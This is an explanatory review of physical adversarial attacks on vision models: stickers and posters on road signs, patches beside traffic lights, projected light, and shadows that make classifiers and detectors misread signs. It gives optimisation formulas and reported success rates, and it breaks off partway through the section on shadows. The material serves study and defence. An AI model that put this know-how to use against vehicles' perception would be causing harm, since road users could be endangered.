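# Optical perturbation attacks on camera-based perception: how physical changes fool image classifiers and face recognition

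## How a camera image becomes a decision, and where it can be disturbed

An optical perturbation attack makes a recognition model give a wrong answer by deliberately changing the light that reaches a camera, or the way the camera records that light, without tampering with its software. Researchers have caused such errors with stickers on road signs, projected patterns, marks on a lens and lamps that flicker too fast for people to notice. A person looking at the same scene would often still read it correctly. The recognition models are neural networks, programs whose output depends on a very large number of numerical weights that developers set by training on labelled images. Driver-assistance systems use them to find signs and vehicles, and phones use them to match faces.

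*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes digital from physical attacks by where they occur relative to the camera. A digital attack edits pixels after the camera has formed the image, while a physical attack alters the object or interferes with the imaging. Editing pixels requires access to the device. An optical attack doesn't, but the camera must capture the change intact, which accounts for much of the subject's difficulty.

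The research began with image files. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues reported that classifiers often changed their answer after an alteration too small for a person to see. Images altered this way became known as adversarial examples. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed such images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and found that many still caused errors. In the same year Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames that misled face recognition. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) credits these two works with starting the discussion of physical attacks, but notes that the printed images seemed to work only straight in front of the camera, when light, distance and angle varied little. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on road signs in 2018, and in 2019 Li and colleagues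 put the pattern on a transparent sheet on the lens instead. Han, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?*, replaced the sheet with a transparent display whose pattern can change, and He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, used only small scratches.

### From the sign to the pixels

In daylight, a stop sign's paint absorbs most of the green and blue light and reflects the red, and the lens focuses some of the reflected light on the sensor. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes the sensor as a grid of photodiodes, semiconductor elements that turn light into electric charge, typically one for each pixel. A photodiode cannot tell colours apart, so manufacturers lay a mosaic of red, green and blue filters over the grid, usually in a layout that Bryce Bayer proposed at Kodak in 1975. A pixel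 under a red filter does not directly measure green or blue.

Exposure determines how much charge builds up. A longer shutter time or a wider aperture lets in more light. The camera can also apply a gain, which amplifies both the signal and its noise. Many sensors have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the image rows one after another, so the top and bottom of a frame record slightly different moments. A converter then turns the signal into numbers, and the result is commonly called a raw image, as in *ILLRAW* (2026). *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021) notes that raw values are proportional to the light that fell on the sensor, so twice the light gives twice the number, until the photodiode is full and the value stops rising.

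Before an image reaches most recognition models, a dedicated chip called the image signal processor turns the raw sensor data into an ordinary colour picture within milliseconds. It subtracts the small value that the sensor records even in complete darkness, fills in defective pixels from their neighbours, and brightens the edges of the picture, where less light arrives. Each pixel records only one colour, so demosaicing estimates the other two from the surrounding pixels. White balance scales the three colours so that a grey surface looks grey under yellow lamplight as well as at noon. In the sequence described in *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025), a 3×3 matrix then converts the sensor's red, green and blue values into standard colours, and tone mapping compresses a wide range of brightness into the narrower range of a display.

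Many of these algorithms are proprietary, and two manufacturers can tune the same chip differently, so the same pattern on a sign may produce different pixel values in two cameras. The settings also depend on the whole scene. With automatic exposure, for example, a strong lamp in one corner of the image can make a sign in another corner appear darker.

A camera records things that the eye does not. Delbracio and colleagues point out that a camera's colour filters do not match the standard curves for human colour vision, so two lights that look identical to a person can give different pixel values. Many sensors also respond to near infrared, light just beyond visible red. A lamp that switches on and off hundreds of times a second looks steady to the eye but can leave bright and dark bands in the rows of a rolling-shutter image.

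Experiments usually report lighting in lux, which measures how much visible light falls on a surface (one lux is one lumen per square metre). An office has roughly 320 to 500 lux and an overcast day about 1,000. Full daylight without direct sun gives 10,000 to 25,000 lux, and direct sunlight 32,000 to 100,000. The brightest indoor test by Han and colleagues, at about 3,000 lux, was brighter than an overcast day but much dimmer than a sunny one. Lux weights each wavelength by the human eye's sensitivity to it, so a lux meter gives the same reading whether a near-infrared lamp is on or off.

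### Three kinds of decision

Before the network runs, software converts the picture to a fixed size, commonly 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the network receives 150,528 numbers.

A classifier computes a score for each possible class and outputs the class with the highest score. The sign classifier that Han and colleagues attacked had 17 classes. An attack succeeds if a wrong class scores higher than the right one.

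Object detection also locates objects in the image. The network proposes rectangles, gives each one a class and a score, and discards those that score below a threshold, which Han and colleagues set at 0.6 for one detector and 0.4 for another. An attacker may only need to push a sign's score below the threshold to remove it from the output. But Han and colleagues found that, in strong light, detectors were harder to mislead than classifiers. They explain that the change must account for the rectangle as well as the class, and that only pixels in and near the rectangle have much influence.

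A face-matching network turns a face image into an embedding, a list of numbers, rather than assigning it to one of a fixed list of classes. Software then compares this embedding with the one stored when the person enrolled. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), and the system declares a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold τ. An attacker can dodge recognition by pushing the similarity to their own stored embedding below τ, or impersonate another person by raising the similarity to that person's embedding above τ. A higher threshold lowers the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the matcher wrongly accepts, but causes the system to reject more legitimate users. Many systems add a separate liveness check to detect photographs and masks.

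### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for the original image, F for the model and δ for the change. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, state the attacker's problem as follows:

maximise D(F(x), F(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here D measures how much the output changes, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) instead look for the smallest δ that produces an error. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, F(x + δ) ≠ F(x), while a targeted attack must produce a chosen answer t, so that F(x + δ) = t.

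The size ‖δ‖ can be measured in several ways. L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. A sticker on a sign is small by L0 and large by L∞, because it covers few pixels but replaces them completely. A faint tint across the whole lens changes every pixel slightly, so it is large by L0 and small by L∞.

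With a physical attack δ is out of direct reach. *VIPA* (2026), which concerns attacks with a projector, writes the physical steps into the problem. In simplified letters, the recorded image is

I = C(P(q), s, v)

where the projector P turns a chosen pattern q into light, the light falls on the scene s, and the camera C records the result from viewpoint v. The attacker chooses q, and the model has to err on I. To search for a good q on a computer, the attacker needs a digital-to-physical mapping, a model that predicts how the pattern will look in the captured image. Attackers usually also optimise for the average effect over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions, a technique known as expectation over transformation. Han and colleagues average over many pictures of one type of sign as well, so that a single pattern serves for stop signs in general.

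### Why many small changes add up

Most later work starts from the explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The simplest model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is w·x. If the input changes by η, the score changes by w·η. When no single input may change by more than ε, the most harmful change raises the score as much as possible by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative one, so η = ε·sign(w). Each of these changes raises the score, and the total increase is ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of inputs.

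For the 224 × 224 picture n is 150,528. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, let every weight have size 0.01, and let each input move by 2/255, which is two of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest in an ordinary 8-bit image. One input alone shifts the score by about 0.00008. Together they shift it by

150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8

If the model converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a shift of that size can raise that probability from 0.3 to 99.7 per cent. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because the increases and decreases it causes in the score largely cancel. The typical shift in the score grows only with the square root of n and is about 0.03 in this example.

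Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, although nonlinear, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. Their fast gradient sign method treats the network as linear in the neighbourhood of one image. It calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the cost J that training tried to reduce, then changes the pixel by ε in that direction. The full perturbation is η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ). With ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. This change is far larger than 2/255, although people can still read the digits.

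### What the linear account leaves out

The worked example has one score and one layer. Goodfellow and colleagues note that with many classes, usually no single change can align with the weights of every class, and in a network with several layers the linear sum overstates the effect of the change.

The linear explanation also predicts that doubling the change doubles the shift in the score, but measured error rates do not follow such a simple pattern. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports error rates of about 63 to 69 per cent for the fast method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as ε ranged from 2 to 32 steps out of 255. Taking many small steps and recalculating the direction after each one works better. In one set of digital images from Kurakin and colleagues, with ε = 4, accuracy was 33.3 per cent under the one-step method and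 12.7 per cent under the repeated one. If the score were linear, the harmful direction would be the same everywhere and recalculating it would not help.

*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews two rival explanations. One is that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" of the space of possible images. The other is that they result from non-robust features, patterns that help predict the class but that a small change can overturn. Guesmi and colleagues list a shortage of training data as another possible cause, and conclude that researchers have not agreed on an explanation.

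For an optical attack, the most important thing this calculation leaves out is the camera. The sum of 11.8 requires the perturbation to have the right sign at all 150,528 inputs. If the imaging chain reversed a quarter of the signs at random, those inputs would cancel another quarter, and the shift would fall by half, to 5.9. If it reversed half of them, the shift would be zero. Blur and demosaicing mix neighbouring pixels, so they most weaken patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next.

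Kurakin and colleagues measured this loss by comparing the accuracy of Inception v3, an image classifier, on digital images and on photographs of the printed images, in samples of 102 images. With ε = 16, the one-step method cut accuracy to 36.3 per cent on the digital images and 36.4 per cent on the photographs, compared with 79.8 per cent on photographs of unaltered prints. A repeated method that steers towards the least likely class cut accuracy to 1.0 per cent on the digital images but only to 60.0 per cent on the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps find subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily. In separate digital tests, changes of brightness and contrast had little effect on the attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80 to 90 per cent of those made with repeated steps.

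*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) later repeated the simple attacks and found that printing distortions destroyed both one-step and multi-step perturbations that took no account of the camera. When the attack instead calculated its steps from the model's outputs for photographed prints, accuracy fell to zero in many cases, with pixel values changed by at most 2 to 16 out of 255. *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues that cameras tend to filter out small perturbations and that physical attacks therefore mostly use visible ones. The 2024 results qualify this view, because they show that a faint pattern can survive, at least on flat prints at close range, if its design takes the printing and photography into account.

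### Where attacks act, and what the attacker knows

A taxonomy by He and colleagues divides attacks into scene-side, active optical and camera-side types. A projector aimed at a sign fits the first two because it alters the scene and adds light during the attack. Classifying attacks by the place or property they exploit avoids this overlap.

| Where the attack acts | Examples | Cameras affected |
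|---|---|---|
| On the object | Printed patch, sticker, projected pattern | Any that view the object and run a susceptible model |
| In front of or on the lens | Translucent sticker, added optical element, scratch, transparent display | The one with the altered optics |
| On the sensor's timing or spectral response | Flickering or pulsed light, infrared light | Those with a suitable shutter or infrared response |

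An infrared beam aimed at a sign hits the object itself, but it belongs in the last row because it works through the sensor's ability to record a wavelength that people can't see. An attack on the lens affects one vehicle wherever it goes, but the attacker first needs access to the camera.

Attacks can be static, meaning fixed once installed, or dynamic, meaning they can be switched or changed while running. A printed sheet on the lens applies the same pattern to every sign on the route, whereas a display can show one pattern for a stop sign, another for a speed limit sign, and none between signs. The scratches described by He and colleagues are static, but they produce a streak only when a compact bright light, such as a headlamp, strikes the damaged spot.

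In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the weights and structure of the victim model to design the perturbation. A black-box attacker lacks that access and has to learn from the model's outputs or rely on transfer, which means that an attack designed for one model also works on another. Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated transfer with prints designed for Inception v3 that also caused errors in a phone app with a different model. Researchers use "grey-box" inconsistently. Guo and colleagues use it to mean partial knowledge of the model, while Guesmi and colleagues use it to mean an attack by transfer. Neither usage covers knowledge of the camera, which matters just as much in optical attacks. He and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who never sees the deployed model's internals but knows roughly its type and the camera's focal length, aperture, sensor size and focus.

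### What a success rate counts

Guo and colleagues define the attack success rate as the number of successful adversarial examples divided by the total number tried. The unit is clear for still images, but researchers have to choose one for video. Han and colleagues use frames, so their rate is the share of all recorded frames containing the sign in which the classifier misclassified the sign or the detector missed it. Their videos averaged 500 frames.

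Suppose an attack causes errors in 50 per cent of the video frames in an experiment. If the errors fill half of the videos, the rate per video is also 50 per cent. If they take up half of every video, the rate per video is 100 per cent when a single error is enough to count a video, and zero when every frame must be wrong. The order of the errors also matters, because a car that misreads a sign from a distance but reads it correctly from closer may still have room to stop. Converting the rate per frame into a rate per drive would also require knowing how many signs the route has, whether the attack is active at each of them, how many frames the software combines before it acts, and whether the driver steps in.

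The choice of images can change the figure as much as the choice of unit. Kurakin and colleagues repeated their photograph test on preselected images that the classifier had labelled correctly when clean and wrongly, with high confidence, when altered. For the one-step method with ε = 16, the error rate on the photographs was 95 per cent, up from 64 per cent in the first test.

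## Patterns printed on or projected onto the object

A pattern on a stop sign has to cause the error at every distance and angle from which a passing car's camera sees it, and in whatever light there is. Kurakin and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty in their test with printed images, because the prints were flat and the phone camera pointed almost straight at them.

### Why a pattern computed on pixels fails in print

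A printer cannot reproduce every colour that a computer can store, and it reproduces many of the others slightly wrongly. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, reviewed 69 works on physical attacks and attributed the attacks' loss of effectiveness to these printing errors and to distortion at the scene from lighting, shadow, rotation or partial covering.

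The farther a printed pattern is from the camera, the less of its fine detail the camera records. *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) uses public collections of traffic-light photographs, in one of which the average light measures 11 by 23 pixels. A poster three times as wide as such a light would span about 33 pixels, and the camera would blend any detail smaller than a pixel. For example, if neighbouring cells of the pattern alternately brighten and darken the surface by the same amount, and each camera pixel covers a block of two by two cells, the changes average to zero and the perturbation does not appear in the image.

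A change of a few degrees in the viewing angle, or a shift of a few pixels in the crop around the sign, moves the pattern relative to the classifier's input pixels. Each part of a fine pattern then lands on a different pixel, where it helps the attack only by chance.

Digital attacks usually spread the change over the whole picture, including the sky behind the sign, which an attacker on the street cannot repaint.

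For a time it was unclear whether attacks could overcome these losses. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that physical attacks were hard to carry out under realistic changes of view. Two groups soon responded with attacks that worked despite such changes.

### Expectation over transformation

One of the two answers came from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. A conventional targeted attack looks for an altered image x′ that makes the classifier as confident as possible in a chosen class c, given that one image. Athalye and colleagues instead choose a range of transformations, written T. Each transformation t turns the attacker's pattern into a picture that the classifier might receive, for example the same print rotated and slightly darker. The attacker then solves

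maximise over x′: E_{t∼T} [ log P(c | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

E is the average over transformations drawn from T, and P(c | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class. The second term penalises visible change from the original x, and λ sets its weight. LAB is a colour space with one channel for lightness and two for colour. The distance between two colours in LAB roughly matches how different they look to a person.

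The algorithm cannot compute the average over infinitely many views exactly, so at each step it draws a few random transformations, calculates how the pattern should change for each, and moves the pattern in the average direction. Calculating these changes requires the classifier's gradients, so this form of the attack is white-box.

Averaging over views favors patterns that work across many of them. Suppose pattern A raises the target's score by 10 when the camera faces it directly and by 0 in nine other views, while pattern B raises it by 4 in all ten. An attack optimized only for the frontal image would select A, but expectation over transformation would select B because its average increase is 4, compared with 1 for A.

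For a flat print, Athalye and colleagues write each transformation as t(x) = Ax + b, where the matrix A rotates, scales and shifts the image and b changes its brightness or adds noise. For a solid object, they simulate a rendering. Each pixel in the rendered view is a weighted sum of points on the object's surface plus a constant, so rendering also has the form Ax + b, and the program recalculates A and b for every pose.

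They tested the method on Inception v3, as Kurakin and colleagues had done. For 1,000 photographs with randomly chosen target classes, the classifier gave the target class for 96.4 per cent of the transformed images on average. For 200 textures on simulated solid objects, the average was 83.4 per cent. They then 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each from many sides. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, something else wrong in 31 and a baseball in 10. The other wrong labels were often related to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

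Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, which is easier to see. The average colour difference was about a hundred times larger for their simulated solid objects than for their flat images. The method also does not guarantee that a perturbation will work from views outside the chosen range. They scaled their flat images only between 0.9 and 1.4 times the original size, whereas a sign grows eightfold in a camera's image as a car approaches from 40 feet to 5.

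### Penalties for unprintable colours and rough patterns

Sharif and colleagues introduced a penalty for colours that a printer cannot produce, in their work on patterned spectacle frames. This non-printability score compares every colour p̂ in the pattern with every colour p in a set of printable colours:

NPS = Σ_p̂ Π_p |p̂ − p|

The product runs over all printable colours, so it is zero if p̂ matches any of them. A colour far from all of them adds a large amount to the sum. Adding this score to the attacker's objective steers the search towards colours that the printer can reproduce, but it does not make the pattern robust to blur or changes in lighting.

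Athalye and colleagues did not use the score. The colours of their 3D prints varied from one print to the next, which would have limited the use of a fixed list of printable colours, so they treated the colour error as one more random transformation. This made the objects work but probably made the perturbation larger than necessary. They expected that a more exact model of the printer's colours would have allowed a smaller one.

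The penalty for roughness is the total variation of the pattern. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, it is

TV(δ) = Σ_{i,j} √[ (δ_{i,j} − δ_{i+1,j})² + (δ_{i,j} − δ_{i,j+1})² ]

where δ_{i,j} is the value of the perturbation in row i and column j. A patch of uniform colour scores zero inside its edges. In the alternating pattern described above, neighbouring cells differ by 2a in both directions, so each cell adds about 2.8a. The penalty therefore favours broad blotches over fine grain. Blotches survive distance and blur, and they also look less like digital noise. In exchange the attacker gives up the fine patterns that mislead a model with the smallest change, which is one reason why printed attacks are usually easy to see.

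### The stop-sign stickers of 2017

The other answer to the doubts about physical attacks became the best-known experiment in the field. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, set out to make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They solved

minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖_p + NPS + E_{x_i} [ J(F(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), c) ]

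M is a mask that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, and the first term keeps the change small. J is the classifier's loss for the target class c, so it falls as the classifier becomes more confident in that wrong answer. T_i rotates and scales the pattern to match the sign in image x_i. The images included both computer-altered ones and real photographs of signs at different distances, angles and light levels, because Eykholt and colleagues thought synthetic transformations alone would miss some physical effects.

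To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first ran an attack that could alter the whole sign but was penalised for changing many pixels. The changes clustered in the areas where the classifier was most sensitive. The researchers then limited the final pattern to shapes resembling graffiti or abstract art, reasoning that people are used to seeing vandalised signs and ignore the damage.

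The researchers attacked two small classifiers that they had built themselves, with full access to the weights. LISA-CNN classified 17 types of American sign with 91 per cent accuracy, and GTSRB-CNN classified German signs with 95.7 per cent accuracy after the researchers replaced the German stop signs in its data with American ones.

In the stationary test, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They counted a success only if the classifier assigned the altered sign to the target class and classified the unaltered sign correctly from the same position. In the drive-by test, a phone on a car filmed the sign as the car approached from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 miles per hour on a straight track, and the researchers ran the classifier on every tenth frame.

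| Pattern on the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary test: positions with the target answer | Drive-by test: sampled frames with the target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 | no result given |
| Abstract black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

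With only 15 positions, a different result in one photograph would change the success rate by almost 7 percentage points. Some successes were also narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN classified the stop sign with abstract stickers as a speed limit sign with a confidence of 0.37, compared with 0.31 for a stop sign.

A larger limitation is that the classifiers take a picture of the sign alone, and the researchers cropped each sign by hand to match the images used to design the attack. When they cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in the picture, the share of images classified as the target class fell to 70 per cent on LISA-CNN and 60 per cent on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still misclassified 90 and 100 per cent of the images, respectively.

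A car has to find a sign before it can classify it, and Lu and colleagues reported that the stickers Eykholt's group designed for road signs did not fool the object detectors of the time. Eykholt's group later announced that an improved version worked on the detector YOLO. The original experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that a static pattern can keep its effect throughout a car's approach to a sign, but only for small classifiers with few classes, when the attacker had full access to the model and the signs were cropped by hand.

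### Printed attacks on signs and traffic lights in 2025

Researchers now attack detectors more often and pay more attention to transfer. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign. Instead of altering a real sign, as the sticker experiment did, DiffSign creates a poster that a detector mistakes for a sign but most people do not.

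A text-to-image diffusion model, which generates a picture from a written description, produced the posters. One term in the objective raises the detector's confidence that it has found the sign. Another uses CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture fits a text, to remove features that would let a person recognise the sign. Without the detection term, the success rate for the stop sign fell to 0.9 per cent in simulated images. Removing the CLIP term hardly changed the success rate, but legible words such as "STOP" then appeared on the posters.

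Ma and colleagues designed the posters using the YOLO v5 detector, printed them and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The table gives the share of video frames with the false sign.

| Light | Stop sign | Speed limit sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, about 18,000 lux | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy, about 7,000 lux | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night, about 80 lux | 47.8% | 96.6% |

The attack transferred well but unevenly to other detectors. On a sunny day, with the camera directly in front, the stop-sign poster worked in 81 per cent of frames on YOLO v11, 99 per cent on DETR and 100 per cent on Faster R-CNN, none of which was used to design it. On YOLO v4 its success rate averaged 64 per cent, falling from 100 per cent within 10 metres to 17 per cent between 25 and 30 metres. Two production cars also displayed the false signs.

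An older attack that optimises individual pixels did much worse on models it was not designed for. In a simulation with 1,000 composite images, it succeeded in 98.6 per cent of cases on YOLO v3, its original target, but in at most 20.4 per cent on any of seven other detectors. Its average over all eight was 17.0 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for DiffSign. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the pixel pattern exploits peculiarities of one network that the others do not share. The simulation did not always match outdoor results, as DiffSign succeeded in only 42.0 per cent of simulated cases on DETR, less than half its outdoor rate.

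It is less certain that people would overlook such a poster. In a user study of 121 participants, 21 per cent thought the DiffSign image contained a real sign, compared with 90 per cent for a genuine one. But only 41 per cent thought the image was likely to appear in daily life. Most of the earlier attacks in the study scored lower.

In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to make patches on road signs less conspicuous by moving them to the rim. Most printed attacks put their patches in the middle of the sign, where drivers look for the number or arrow. Ji and colleagues instead generated patches that follow the rim and match the sign's colour and texture. They tested four classifier architectures, and printed samples continued to work from various distances and angles. The highest success rate was 90 per cent, but this was against classifiers, which do not have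 to find the sign first.

A traffic light is harder to attack with a print because its appearance changes while the pattern stays the same, and because an attacker can't easily cover it. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore put the patch directly below the light, where posters often hang, and tried to make YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 report a red light as green. Their objective combined the detectors' classification and localization losses with the smoothness penalty and a penalty on green areas, which could otherwise make the detector report an additional light on the patch itself. With white-box access, they changed detections from red to green on images from four public datasets, and YOLOv7 was slightly more vulnerable. They judged the printed patches by eye and presented examples instead of success rates, so their results don't allow a numerical comparison with DiffSign.

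In a test with a portable light from a construction site, adding the location term made the attack succeed on digital images. The printed patch, however, stopped the detector from reporting red but did not make it report green.

The same group then drove a research vehicle whose software combines detections from several cameras with a map and earlier frames. Under a clear sky, the patch only slightly reduced the system's confidence. Under an overcast sky, the system sometimes classified the red light as green, mostly at medium distances, and the vehicle then continued towards the light without slowing. The system began to recover the correct colour closer than 7 metres and always did so below 2 metres. A patch under one light had no effect where several lights applied to the same lane, because the system relied on the others. Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that such a system is much harder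 to mislead than a single network.

### Projected patterns and the optics of the surface

A projector can put a pattern on an object that the attacker never touches, and can remove it again at once. But the colour that the camera records then depends on the projector, the surface and the other light in the scene. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, built a digital-to-physical mapping for this case and named the resulting attack OPAD. In slightly changed notation, the image g that the camera captures when the computer sends the pattern f to the projector is

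g = V · r(f) + b

The function r describes how much red, green and blue light the projector emits for each input value. Doubling an input value does not generally double the emitted light. The function depends on the projector and does not change with the scene.

V describes the surface and the camera's colour response. At each point it is a 3×3 matrix whose entries are how strongly the projector's red, green and blue light each raise the camera's red, green and blue values. On the red paint of a stop sign, the entries for green and blue light are small, while the white letters reflect all three colours. The vector b is the background light, which is present even when the projector shows no pattern. A few photographs of the object under known illumination are enough to estimate the model.

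The attack starts from a uniform illumination f₀, which gives a plain image g₀. Because the projector is already on, the pattern can darken some points relative to g₀ as well as brighten others. Most classifiers still give the right answer under the uniform light. The attacker looks for a change η in the captured image:

maximise over η: L(g₀ + η, c), subject to ‖η‖ < α and η ∈ Ω

L rises as the classifier's output moves towards the target class c, and α limits how much the object's appearance may change. Ω is the set of changes that this projector can produce on this surface. To stay within Ω, the algorithm takes one step of a digital attack on the captured image, then uses the model in reverse to find the projector input that the new image would require. It clips any values outside the projector's range, computes the image that the clipped pattern would produce, and starts the next step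 from that image.

Gnanasambandam and colleagues derive the limit of the attack from Ω. In an invented example, the background contributes 0.2 to one colour at one pixel and the projector can add up to 0.5, so the camera value can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7. If the surface reflects so little of that colour that the projector can add only 0.05, the value cannot exceed 0.25, and a pattern that needs 0.4 is impossible. With three colours, the reachable values form a solid in colour space. This solid becomes very thin when the surface is shiny or a colour is already close to the camera's maximum, because different projector inputs then produce almost the same recorded colour.

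An attack can succeed only if some image that the classifier assigns to the target class lies both inside Ω and within the limit α. If none does, a better search algorithm won't help. Gnanasambandam and colleagues therefore claim to know exactly which objects they can attack. But their analysis assumes a linear classifier, whose boundary between two classes is flat. For a deep network, the same geometry explains why some surfaces are hard to attack, but it doesn't predict whether a particular attack will succeed.

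The experimental results are consistent with the geometry. Against the classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50, 31 of 64 targeted attempts on four real objects succeeded. The surface made a large difference. Of the 16 attempts on each object, all succeeded on a cardigan, 8 on a basketball, 4 on a mug and 3 on a teddy bear. The choice of network mattered much less: 17 of 32 attempts succeeded on VGG-16 and 14 of 32 on ResNet-50.

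Another test compared OPAD with an earlier method that applies the same colour correction across the whole scene. The goal was to make VGG-16 classify a book as each of 15 randomly chosen classes. OPAD succeeded for 10 classes and the earlier method for 3, which is good evidence for modelling the surface point by point, although the test used only one object.

OPAD also made a classifier read a real metal stop sign outdoors as a speed limit of 30. In another test on such a sign, one projection still worked when the camera moved by 30 degrees. It failed when the camera zoomed out too far or when the camera's sensitivity was so high that many pixels reached their maximum value. The patterns were always visible, and Gnanasambandam and colleagues concede that they cannot make the attack unnoticeable, because the projected change must be strong enough to survive the optics and mislead the classifier.

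### Projection onto a stop sign, and the effect of daylight

In *SLAP* (short-lived adversarial perturbations), Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) aimed a projector at a stop sign so that approaching vehicles would fail to detect it. Unlike a sticker, which affects every passing car and remains as evidence, a projection can target one vehicle and then disappear. The attacker needs a line of sight to the sign but doesn't have to touch it.

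Lovisotto and colleagues used a small neural network for the digital-to-physical mapping, instead of a matrix for each point. They projected a series of plain colours onto the sign, recorded the results, and trained the network to predict the captured colour from the colours of the surface and the projected light. An attacker can calculate gradients through this network and use them to optimise the projector's input. They also optimised the pattern over many viewing conditions, as in expectation over transformation.

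Projection produced only a small range of colours. Most projections on a stop sign turn out reddish, whereas a printed patch can be black or white. The camera also needed a few frames to settle each time the projected colour changed, so a pattern that switches very quickly might not appear as intended.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested two detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, and the two sign classifiers from the sticker experiment. The attack's success depended heavily on ambient light. In dim surroundings, it worked in up to 99 per cent of camera frames, over a variety of distances and angles. Patterns designed using the two detectors also fooled Google's commercial image-recognition service in up to 100 per cent of cases. Both figures are the best results from several conditions.

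In an example from Lovisotto and colleagues, a projector that emits 2,000 lumens adds about 2,000 lux when it spreads its light over one square metre. If the ambient light on a surface is A and the projector adds P, the brightest point the projector can create is (A + P)/A times as bright as a point of the same colour that the projector leaves unlit.

| Surroundings | Ambient light | Brightest point relative to an unlit one |
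|---|---|---|
| Street at night, as in the DiffSign test | 80 lux | 26 times |
| Office | 500 lux | 5 times |
| Sunny day | 18,000 lux | 1.11 times |

On the sunny day, the projector can change the sign's brightness by only 11 per cent. Automatic exposure cannot restore the difference, because it scales the lit and unlit points alike. To regain the factor of 5, the projector would have to add 72,000 lux, 36 times as much as in the example. In OPAD's notation, b has grown while V has stayed the same. The camera must shorten its exposure to avoid saturation, which shrinks the set of reachable images.

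Unlike projected patterns, printed ones work better in brighter light because they only reflect the light that falls on them. The success rate of the DiffSign stop-sign poster fell by almost half between a sunny day and night, when projectors work best. An attacker could in principle use a printed pattern by day and a projector at night.

### Shadows and reflected sunlight

In bright sunlight, an attacker can block some of the light instead of trying to outshine it. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) searches for a triangular shadow that makes a classifier misclassify a sign. It argues that people notice laser beams and projected patterns but are used to shadows.

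The attack simulates a shadow by converting the image to the LAB colour space and multiplying the lightness of every pixel inside the triangle by a factor k. Measurements from 400 photographs of real shadows supported this model. Compared with the area outside the shadow, lightness inside it was on average 0.43 times as high, while the values of the two colour channels were 0.99 and 0.90 times as high.

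The attacker then has to choose only six numbers, the coordinates of the triangle's three corners. The attack is black-box, using only the classifier's confidence scores. It searches by particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly moves each triangle in a group of candidates towards the best positions that it and the group have found so far. For use outdoors, Zhong and colleagues average over simulated changes in distance, angle and blur, and over different values of k.

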